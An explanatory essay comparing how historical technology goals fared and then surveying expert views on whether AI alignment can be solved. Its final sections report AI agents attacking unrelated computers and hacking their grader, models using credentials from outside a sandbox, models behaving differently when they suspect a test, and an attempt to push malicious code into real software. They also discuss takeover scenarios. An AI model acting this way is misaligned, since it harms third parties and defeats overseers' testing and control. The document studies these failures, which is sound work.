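|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close existence proof | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fast, clear feedback | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Staged testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
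| Agreed measure of success | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Useful partial results | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| No opponent that adapts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One problem, not many | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Little need for public consent | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help from progress elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
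| *Deadline met?* | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Solved by late 2026?* | No | Largely | No | Some cancers | No | Licensed in Finland | Yes |

Many of these marks are debatable. No case had a close existence proof. The human brain showed that translation was possible, but nobody could copy how it does so. By 1961 a cosmonaut had orbited the Earth and a Soviet probe had crashed into the Moon, but nothing had landed there gently or come back.

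Feedback is marked "partly" for different reasons. A fusion experiment is over in seconds, but the next machine takes years to build, and physicists misread ZETA's neutrons for months. Any reader can spot a bad translation, but in the 1960s comparing a handful of them took people many hours. Flight tests quickly show how an air taxi flies, but not how many commuters will pay to use it.

Fusion is rated only "partly" for an agreed measure because physicists and utilities want different things. *Harnessing energy from laser fusion* (Atzeni and Callahan, 2024) treats scientific breakeven, which a laser machine reached in December 2022, as the critical milestone. MIT Sloan describes a newer measure, economic gain, which compares what a plant earns with what it costs. Economic gain also has to exceed 1, and a machine can reach scientific breakeven without coming near that.

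The repository's mark is based on the rock, which does not adapt. Nevada's politicians did adapt, but counting them as an opponent would change the mark to "no" and count the same difficulty twice, since the row on consent already covers it. That row is about whether people outside the project had to accept a risk or change their habits. It leaves out funding, which every case needed. An HIV vaccine gets a "yes" because researchers could find one without the public's agreement, although people would have to turn up for injections for it to be used.

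Translation is "partly" one problem because there are thousands of languages but one method has served many of them. Help from elsewhere is the hardest feature to judge in advance. In 1954 anyone could see that computers were improving, but the web was unforeseeable. Fusion gets a "no" for this feature because hardly anyone else in 1955 needed to confine a hot plasma. But the superconductors in the newest fusion magnets come from a 1986 discovery by physicists who were not working on fusion.

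### Why know-how grows unevenly

The feedback row is the only one in which the Moon landing alone has a "yes". The economist Richard Nelson had already argued that feedback largely determines where know-how grows. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) asks why people have become so much better at computing and at treating some diseases, but hardly any better at teaching children or managing firms. Money is part of the answer, since drug companies expect little profit from tropical diseases. But many wants remain unmet even though meeting them could make someone a fortune.

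Nelson argues that people improve a practice by trying a well-defined change, learning reliably whether it helped, and repeating the change elsewhere. They progress faster if they can experiment away from real use, as aircraft designers did in wind tunnels. The results build up an applied science, which suggests better things to try. A strong science therefore helps a technology progress, but it is also partly a result of the technology being easy to experiment on.

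People can solve some problems without a theory of why the solution works. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. Almost anyone can correctly follow an instruction to drink lime juice, so the remedy worked on every ship. A teaching method that works in one school is much harder to copy, because its success depends on the teacher, the other children and what happens at home. Nobody can list exactly which parts mattered, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson calls the know-how for dividing up and coordinating people's work a social technology, as opposed to physical technologies such as drugs and machines.

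One solution is to replace social technology with physical technology. Factories did this by breaking work into fixed routines and then building machines to carry them out. Engineers could then experiment on the machines. Nelson doubts that schools should go far in this direction, because most people value the differences between children that make teaching hard to standardise.

The essay contains no new data, and Nelson calls it "a very preliminary exploration". It cites an earlier study by Nelson and a colleague, which found that industries advanced faster when they drew on stronger sciences. Money could produce the same correlation by speeding up both the science and the industry.

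Nelson also thought a physical technology could stall if people could not get clear evidence about it, and gave breast cancer as an example. But the American death rate from breast cancer had by then been falling for thirteen years, largely because of better treatment.

### Vaccination and the teaching of reading

In 1966 Alvin Weinberg, who ran a nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, asked whether technology could solve social problems. He coined the phrase "technological fix" for inventions that do. According to *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018), one of his examples was the cigarette filter, which he thought obviously better than laws or health campaigns. Filters turned out to do little for smokers' health, but the fall in smoking did improve health.

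Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, tried to work out when such fixes succeed. They published three rules in *Nature* in 2008, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

1. Cause and effect: the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
2. Clear criteria: people must be able to judge its effects in a fairly unambiguous and uncontroversial way.
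3. Existing core: research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that people already have.

Sarewitz and Nelson derived the rules mainly by contrasting vaccination with the teaching of reading. A vaccine prevents a disease almost by itself, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system. People can see cases fall, and researchers have been improving vaccines for more than two centuries. No method of teaching reading has dominated for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

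They may have been too pessimistic about reading. In 2000 a US government panel found good evidence for phonics, which systematically teaches children how letters correspond to sounds. But many schools kept using other methods, which supports the broader point that a practice spreads less easily than a product. Sarewitz later applied the same contrast to COVID-19 in *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The benefit of a mask depends on its material, how people wear it and how close they stand, and a century of study has done little to settle the size of that benefit. Sarewitz concluded that vaccines are "an exception, not an exemplar".

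The rules fit several of the seven cases. In 1961 the Moon planners had rockets to improve, and anyone could tell whether a crew had landed. Translation had no technical core to improve in 1954, and fusion had none until the tokamak. The rules also correctly separate childhood leukaemia, for which doctors had drugs to improve and quick tests, from pancreatic cancer.

But the rules fail for an HIV vaccine, even though vaccination is their model of success. In 1984 a working vaccine would clearly have prevented the disease, a trial could have shown this by counting infections, and the hepatitis B vaccine gave researchers a modern method to build on. The problem arguably lacked a core because there was no existing HIV vaccine to improve, but there was no polio vaccine before the first one, either. If the core has to be a vaccine against the same disease, the rule can predict improvements but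 not whether anyone will find the first solution.

The rules predict trouble for nuclear waste over the criteria for success, which are open to argument because nobody can run a 100,000-year test. But the American project stopped mainly because Nevada refused to host it. Sarewitz and Nelson did discuss such conflicts. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, quotes them as saying that a good fix lets people keep the differences in values and interests that block other solutions. A repository lets almost everyone keep those differences, except the people who live near it.

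Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change and concluded, according to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, that research should concentrate on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Air capture fits the cause-and-effect rule well, because it removes the gas whatever fuel people burn. Since 2008, however, solar panels have become more than 90% cheaper, while air capture still removes far less than a thousandth of yearly emissions. Solar panels arguably met the rules too, since they had a standard core and an obvious measure in the cost of electricity. The rules therefore leave a lot of room for judgment, even when their inventors apply them.

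Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with little theory and no standard core to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, and propose a score that combines experts' opinions on all three. A technology that completely fails any one rule scores zero, as Volta's battery would have.

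### Small units and few connections

Solar panels had another advantage, which the three rules leave out. They are small, and factories make millions of them. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model to explain why this percentage differs between technologies.

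In the model, a design is a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of any others that depend on it. At each step, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and its dependents. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

Suppose each cost can be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely, and every component now costs 0.1. If a component affects only itself, a random change is an improvement one time in ten. If it also affects two others, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens only about once in 220 attempts. In the long run, the cost after *y* attempts is proportional to

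*y*^(−1/(*γd\**))

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and *d\** is the design complexity. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, *d\** is that number. Otherwise the slowest-improving component determines *d\**. If *γ* is 1, halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to double when *d\** is 1, grow eightfold when it is 3, and grow about a thousandfold when it is 10. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate. A design with one bad bottleneck also improves erratically, with long pauses and occasional jumps.

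McNerney and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the long-run rate in computer simulations, but they did not test it on real technologies. They suggested that others could test it with engineers' charts of which parts affect which. The inventor in their model also learns nothing from earlier attempts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that the model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology, which Nelson considers central.

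*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared real energy technologies ranging from small household devices to large power plants. Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, meaning that their costs fell by more with each doubling of total capacity. Unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in learning rates. Technologies with cheaper units also took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in that time. Unit cost was more strongly linked to complexity, accounting for 77% of the variation in the number of parts among technologies that people use directly, such as appliances and vehicles.

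In data on 350 electricity projects, the risk of a cost overrun tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall for solar and wind farms. A bigger solar farm mostly has more copies of the same panel. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, likewise names modularity and speed as the keys to growth, and calls slow, custom-made projects "dumb scale-up".

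These are correlations, and Wilson and colleagues say the correlations omit other influences, such as profitability. They also point out exceptions. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed new roads and new habits. Nuclear plants became more expensive with experience but still spread, with strong government support. Some large things, such as long-haul flights, have no small substitute.

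Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that plants as large, complex and customised as fusion power stations typically become only 2–8% cheaper each time the number built doubles. Published projections for fusion had assumed 8–20%. Going from one plant to about a thousand takes ten doublings, which would cut the cost per plant by 18–57% at the lower rates and by 57–89% at the higher ones.

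The Apollo program went against nearly all of this advice. The Saturn V had about three million parts, and NASA launched only thirteen of them. But the research is mostly about how quickly a technology becomes cheap and common, and Apollo could succeed without either. The research is therefore far more relevant to whether a technology will come into wide use than to whether anyone will get a first version to work.

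### Eventually and on time

The features that help a problem get solved eventually seem to differ from those that help it get solved on time. Useful partial results and help from other fields mainly make eventual success more likely. Machine translation had both, and cancer research has produced useful partial results, such as treatments that add a year of life. But each fusion machine that fell short produced only knowledge, and building the next one depended on governments' willingness to keep funding the work.

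*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides broader evidence about help from other fields. It divides almost all American patents into 1,757 fields and uses how central each field's patents are in the citation network to estimate how fast the field improves. A central position is a sign that ideas flow between that field and others. In earlier tests on 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, centrality was the best predictor found. The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 229% for some network software. Most fields' rates have not been measured directly, and the estimates cover only technologies that already work.

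Outside help is much less useful for meeting a deadline, because the people who provide it have their own aims and timetables. Machine translation had to wait for the web and for graphics chips. The Moon landing also relied on outside help, but most of it, missiles and rocket engines, already existed by 1961. Planners who still need a breakthrough in another field have to forecast that field as well as their own.

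For the Moon landing, fast feedback mattered more than useful partial results. Putting an astronaut in Earth orbit did not fulfil any part of Kennedy's promise, but NASA got the answer to a definite question from each flight in time for the next one. Congress also kept paying for the programme. The table omits money and urgency, partly because nobody in 1961 could have known that Congress would pay for so long. This is a serious omission, because even with the other features, NASA would not have met the deadline without the money.

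Both problems that involved an adapting opponent missed their deadlines, but so did four of the five that didn't. Having no opponent removes one cause of delay, but many others remain.

### What seven cases can show

Nine yes-or-no features can combine in 512 ways, but the table covers only seven promises. Only one of them came true on time, so any feature unique to the Moon landing will look like a cause of success. When a row contains a single "yes", chance alone would place it under the Moon landing one time in seven. Kennedy also chose his goal partly because engineers thought it feasible, so some of the Moon landing's good marks may reflect that choice.

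Hindsight makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Anyone who fills in the table today knows how each case ended and tends to fill in the debatable cells to match. In 1984 researchers could already infect chimpanzees with HIV, so a hopeful observer might well have rated the vaccine "partly" for feedback. The pattern also depends on how cases are defined. Cancer scores badly as a single column, but testicular cancer alone would have scored well in most rows.

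A fairer test would use hundreds of problems, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes, and judges who saw only documents from the time. Japan's forecasting surveys would be a good source, but nobody seems to have scored their topics for features like these.

The marks can also change. Yaqub argues that better animal models made polio an easier problem. Automatic scoring later moved translation's mark for an agreed measure from "no" to at least "partly". A bad mark therefore reflects the instruments available at the time, and it can be a reason to build better ones before spending heavily on solutions.

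Comparing efforts within a case is more informative than comparing, say, a rocket with a virus, because more stays the same. HIV drugs and HIV vaccines faced the same virus in the same decades, but only the drug researchers got quick, clear results, and only the drugs succeeded. The drugs also had an easier task, since they only had to suppress the virus, while a vaccine had to train the immune system to block it. Still, fast, clear feedback is the feature that best withstands the objections, with further support from Yaqub's 34 diseases and Nelson's examples.

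The need for public consent comes second. Finland and the United States both had designs for nuclear waste repositories that satisfied technical reviewers, but only Finland gave the host town a final veto, and only Finland has licensed a repository. Finland's problem was also easier, so consent doesn't fully explain its success. The evidence for small, repeatable units covers many more technologies than either comparison, but it mainly concerns the cost of technologies that already work. The presence of an opponent that adapts is a weaker guide to failure than it first appears, because combinations of drugs overcame HIV's ability to mutate once doctors could measure the drugs' effects.

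## Claims that AI alignment will or will not be solved

Hardly anyone who works on alignment says it is certain to be solved. Optimists mostly say a solution is likely, or only that the problem is tractable, meaning that work on it brings progress. A tractable problem may still be unsolved when people need the solution. Pessimists disagree about whether alignment is impossible or just far beyond what people can do now. Most of the dispute is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, not today's models.

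### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in four years, which put the deadline in July 2027. The team was to have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI called the goal very ambitious and admitted that it might fail, so the deadline was more a target than a prediction. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and have it solve the rest of the problem.

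OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised. As with the American fusion schedules of 1976, meeting the deadline depended on resources that never came, so the team's end is weak evidence about how hard the problem is. The deadline is now seven months away, and nobody has met the goal.

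### Leike's automated researcher

Leike moved to Anthropic and kept the plan. In 2023 he had told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that it was "pretty likely going to work". By January 2026, Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, was more optimistic than he had ever been, though he claimed only that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". His argument is roughly this:

1. People don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.
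2. Researchers can check such an AI's work, because it is in their own field and checking is usually easier than doing.
3. Developers can already make models of nearly this ability behave well, often by simple changes to training.
4. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of human ability could too.
5. Therefore people can probably solve alignment by building this researcher.

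Premise 4 assumes without justification that a solution is possible. Leike qualifies premise 2 the most. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that have no clear right answer and made little progress. Alignment research is partly such a task, though he thinks researchers can measure progress in many areas of it.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader who replied to the essay, is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human scientists make different ones and so catch one another's. If five reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies with identical blind spots, all five miss it 20% of the time.

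Leike thinks alignment can be solved, but he doesn't infer from this that it will be. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he writes.

### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, made a more confident case in *AI is easy to control*, an essay of November 2023. Their main points fit together like this:

1. Parents and societies shape children's values fairly well, although they can't see or adjust what happens in a child's brain.
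2. Developers can inspect every number in a neural network, copy it, reset it and test it in any situation they invent. Training also adjusts each of those numbers directly.
3. Human values are all over the text that models learn from, and are simple enough for models to learn before they become dangerous.
4. Therefore controlling an AI should be easier than bringing up a person.

Critics of premise 2 reply that seeing every number in a model doesn't mean understanding them, just as anyone can see every letter of a coded message without being able to read it. Belrose and Pope answer that training works without anyone understanding the numbers, because the computer calculates which way to adjust each one. But it adjusts them towards whatever earns a high score. If the people or programs giving the scores can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, training will produce persuasive answers.

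Premise 3 has held up best. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how researchers once doubted that machines could learn human values at all, and how models then learned to understand them from text. However, a model can understand values without acting on them.

Some researchers have moved towards this view. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by about a factor of seven, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

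### Probes, reactors and hackers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California. The claim in the title has a condition, which The Decoder quotes. It covers a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques". In outline, the book argues:

1. Developers don't design an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody knows what goals result.
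2. Those goals will almost certainly differ from the intended ones, in ways that matter once the AI can do much more than it could in training.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take control from people, and would be able to.
4. People couldn't learn from this failure, because it would kill them.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence this way, everyone will die.

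Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI alignment with three kinds of engineering, the first of which is launching space probes. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground but can't replace a valve after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because of a leak in its fuel system.

Nuclear reactors show how little warning a runaway process can give. In Fermi's first reactor, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and power doubled every minute or two. Power rose this slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge seconds late. Above a ratio of about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 had a safe range nearly as narrow and did not fully understand their reactor.

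In computer security, a flaw that ordinary users might trigger once in a billion attempts is still dangerous, because an attacker looks for it and then triggers it every time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find the gaps in its safeguards in the same way.

These are good reasons to expect a first attempt to fail. But engineers have repaired distant probes by radio, hundreds of reactors run safely, and software companies survive break-ins and fix the flaws. In all three fields, people learned from disasters that left them able to try again. The conclusion that everyone dies depends on premise 4, which the comparisons illustrate but can't prove. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair,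 since nobody can test a claim about superintelligence before superintelligence exists, though people can test some of the steps leading up to it.

Neither author says that alignment is impossible. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's bleakest forecast, from a post dated April Fool's Day 2022, that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky placed the alignment of superintelligence "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

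### What no program can check

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) draws on theorems about the limits of computation. The most relevant is Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. If "never harms people" is such a property, no procedure can check it for every program.

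In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof that no procedure can correctly determine whether every program is harmful. For any program *P* that does no harm itself, one can write a new program that runs *P* and then does something harmful if *P* finishes. The new program is harmful only if *P* finishes, so a perfect harm checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

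The proof is correct, but developers need only one safe program, not a way to judge every possible program, and they can choose one that is easy to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops is provably harmless, and engineers have proved that a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification. Gabriel Melo and colleagues made a similar point about AI in 2025, proposing to build systems only from parts with proven properties. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, or mathematically define doing what people intend. Rice's theorem doesn't make these serious practical obstacles permanent.

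Yampolskiy also imagines ordering an AI to disobey. The AI disobeys whether or not it follows the order. This shows that no system can obey every order, but no user needs one that can.

His better argument is that an AI that makes a billion decisions a second and gets one in a trillion wrong makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. This matters a great deal if a single mistake can be fatal, but much less if people or other systems can correct most mistakes.

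### Steam engine, Apollo or P versus NP

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) leaves open how difficult alignment will be and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more capable than they are, and should not build one. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until AI became very powerful.

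A few months later Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew the range as a graph. Its scale of difficulty runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. People built steam engines before they had a theory of heat, and learned from boilers that burst. P versus NP is a question about which problems computers can solve quickly, and mathematicians had failed to settle it in the half century before Olah's graph. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures, so that part of the scale may look less difficult now. Apollo is also a slightly odd marker, because in 1961 its planners thought they needed no breakthrough.

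Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, uses this scale to explain why he is still worried. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". If the whole job were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, alignment would be a steam-engine problem. But he thinks it may well be at the Apollo level, because researchers have not yet met the parts that were supposed to be hard. Early in 2024 he had given three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, each with the chance that it would be catastrophic:

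| Source of misalignment | Chance in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training by reward brings out a misaligned "persona", or character | 10–15% | Researchers have met only the easy version |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Researchers have hardly met it yet |

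In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's colleague Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to solve it.

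### A question of effort

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating the outcome as fixed. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down because he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives hardly any argument for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

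Others also make their forecasts depend on effort. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". In MIRI's *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect current methods to lead to human extinction, but think governments can prevent it with a sufficiently aggressive policy. Soares once said he was pessimistic because so few people worked on the central parts of the technical problem, not because it was extraordinarily hard. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what companies and governments will do, as it was for nuclear waste.

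### Do failures show themselves early?

Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has turned out easier than people feared, because developers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive, and learn from each mistake. He argues that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training, and have progressed smoothly so far. The last reason has become weaker. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

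Hubinger agrees that failures have been easy to spot, but thinks this is partly because the models were not very good at hiding them. They wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning, and some attempted blackmail like villains in a story. He expects training to favour different characters as models improve. Training discards the character of a superintelligence if the model is too weak to imitate one convincingly. A stronger model can play that character, and if the character is misaligned, it may hide this well. Once a model fakes good behaviour, rewarding good results no longer corrects its goals.

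To get evidence before that happens, researchers deliberately train misaligned models, called model organisms, and test whether their methods detect and fix the faults. This form of staged testing works only to the extent that the artificial faults resemble real ones.

Amodei describes a real failure from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book, say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it had been worse than the company implied. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, even if no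 worse aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. An optimist can point out that this failure was visible and did little damage, but an early failure is useful only if somebody notices and responds in time.

### Do methods carry over?

Leike expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But present methods rely on people reading and judging what a model did. Leike and Hubinger both say these methods will stop working when models do things that people can't follow, which Leike calls the hard problem. He hopes to have the automated researcher before that happens.

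That requires a period in which AI is about as good as a human researcher and not much better. Bensinger and colleagues doubt that such a period would last. They note that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. Go may be a poor guide, because language models have spent several years passing through the range of human ability in different subjects.

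Even a good method could fail if it has to work many times in a row. If each generation of AI aligns the next, and each step works 98% of the time, the chance that all of the first twenty steps work is only 67%. Irving has long worked on debate, one way to make the steps more reliable. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may be able to spot a lie with an opponent's help but not alone. Greenblatt says that basic methods for supervising more capable models have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models become very superhuman.

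Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, said in a November 2026 interview that he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence on its own. Several together might do better. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. But the approaches probably aren't independent, because the same problem, such as a model that hides its goals, could make them all fail.

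### What counts as solved

Leike, Russell and Yampolskiy set different standards for solving alignment, so the same results could satisfy Leike but not the other two. Leike considers the job nearly done once people have an AI researcher they trust more than themselves. Russell wants to reduce the risk to the level that society accepts from nuclear reactors, which he thinks means making AI millions of times safer. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that holds forever.

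The probabilities people give also measure different things:

| Who | When | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | 2023 | About 1% | AI takes over |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takes over within one year |
| Amodei | By early 2026 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
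| Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% | AI destroys humanity within a century |

Christiano's figure looks similar to Hubinger's but is much more alarming, because it covers one year instead of ten. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that alignment will be solved. People might never solve it but still survive because they decide not to build a superintelligence, or they might find a method that a careless company fails to use.

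## How alignment compares with the historical cases

Alignment can be assessed on the same nine features as the seven historical cases, but the answers depend on which AI systems people want to align. The table therefore gives separate answers for today's models and for systems far more capable than people. As before, a "yes" should make success more likely.

| Feature | Today's models | Systems far more capable than people |
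|---|---|---|
| Close existence proof | Partly | No |
| Fast, clear feedback | Partly | No |
| Staged testing | Yes | Partly |
| Agreed measure of success | Partly | No |
| Useful partial results | Yes | Partly |
| No opponent that adapts | Partly | No |
| One problem, not many | Partly | Partly |
| Little need for public consent | Yes | Yes |
| Help from progress elsewhere | Yes | Partly |

Today's models get the same marks as machine translation in seven of the nine rows. Far more capable systems get the same marks as the HIV vaccine in seven rows and worse marks in the other two. These resemblances depend on the marks being right, and an optimist would give higher marks in several rows.

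Nobody has seen anything far more capable than people that reliably does what people intend. A well-behaved model shows only that models of similar ability can behave well. Developers can't yet guarantee good behaviour even from these models, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute.

Companies train their models in similar ways, so one alignment method could serve many models, as one translation method served many languages. But developers have to solve at least two problems: how to give a model the intended goals and how to verify that it has them. Researchers can work on both without asking the public, though governments might have to make companies use an expensive solution. Progress elsewhere gives researchers faster chips and better AI assistants, but it also makes the systems they have to align more capable,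 whereas faster chips did not make French harder to translate.

### Falling numbers and recognised tests

Developers can sometimes reduce bad behaviour quickly. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. That November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Fusion researchers usually had to wait years for a new machine before they could learn as much.

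But a model may behave better because it recognises a test. In 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suppose a hypothetical model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in three of the other four. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 3%, while the rate in real use, with nothing to suggest a test, could be 75%.

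A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the idea. Anthropic examined activity inside the model to look for cases where it did act on it. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, Anthropic linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because of test awareness.

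In July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in an AISI security test and tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

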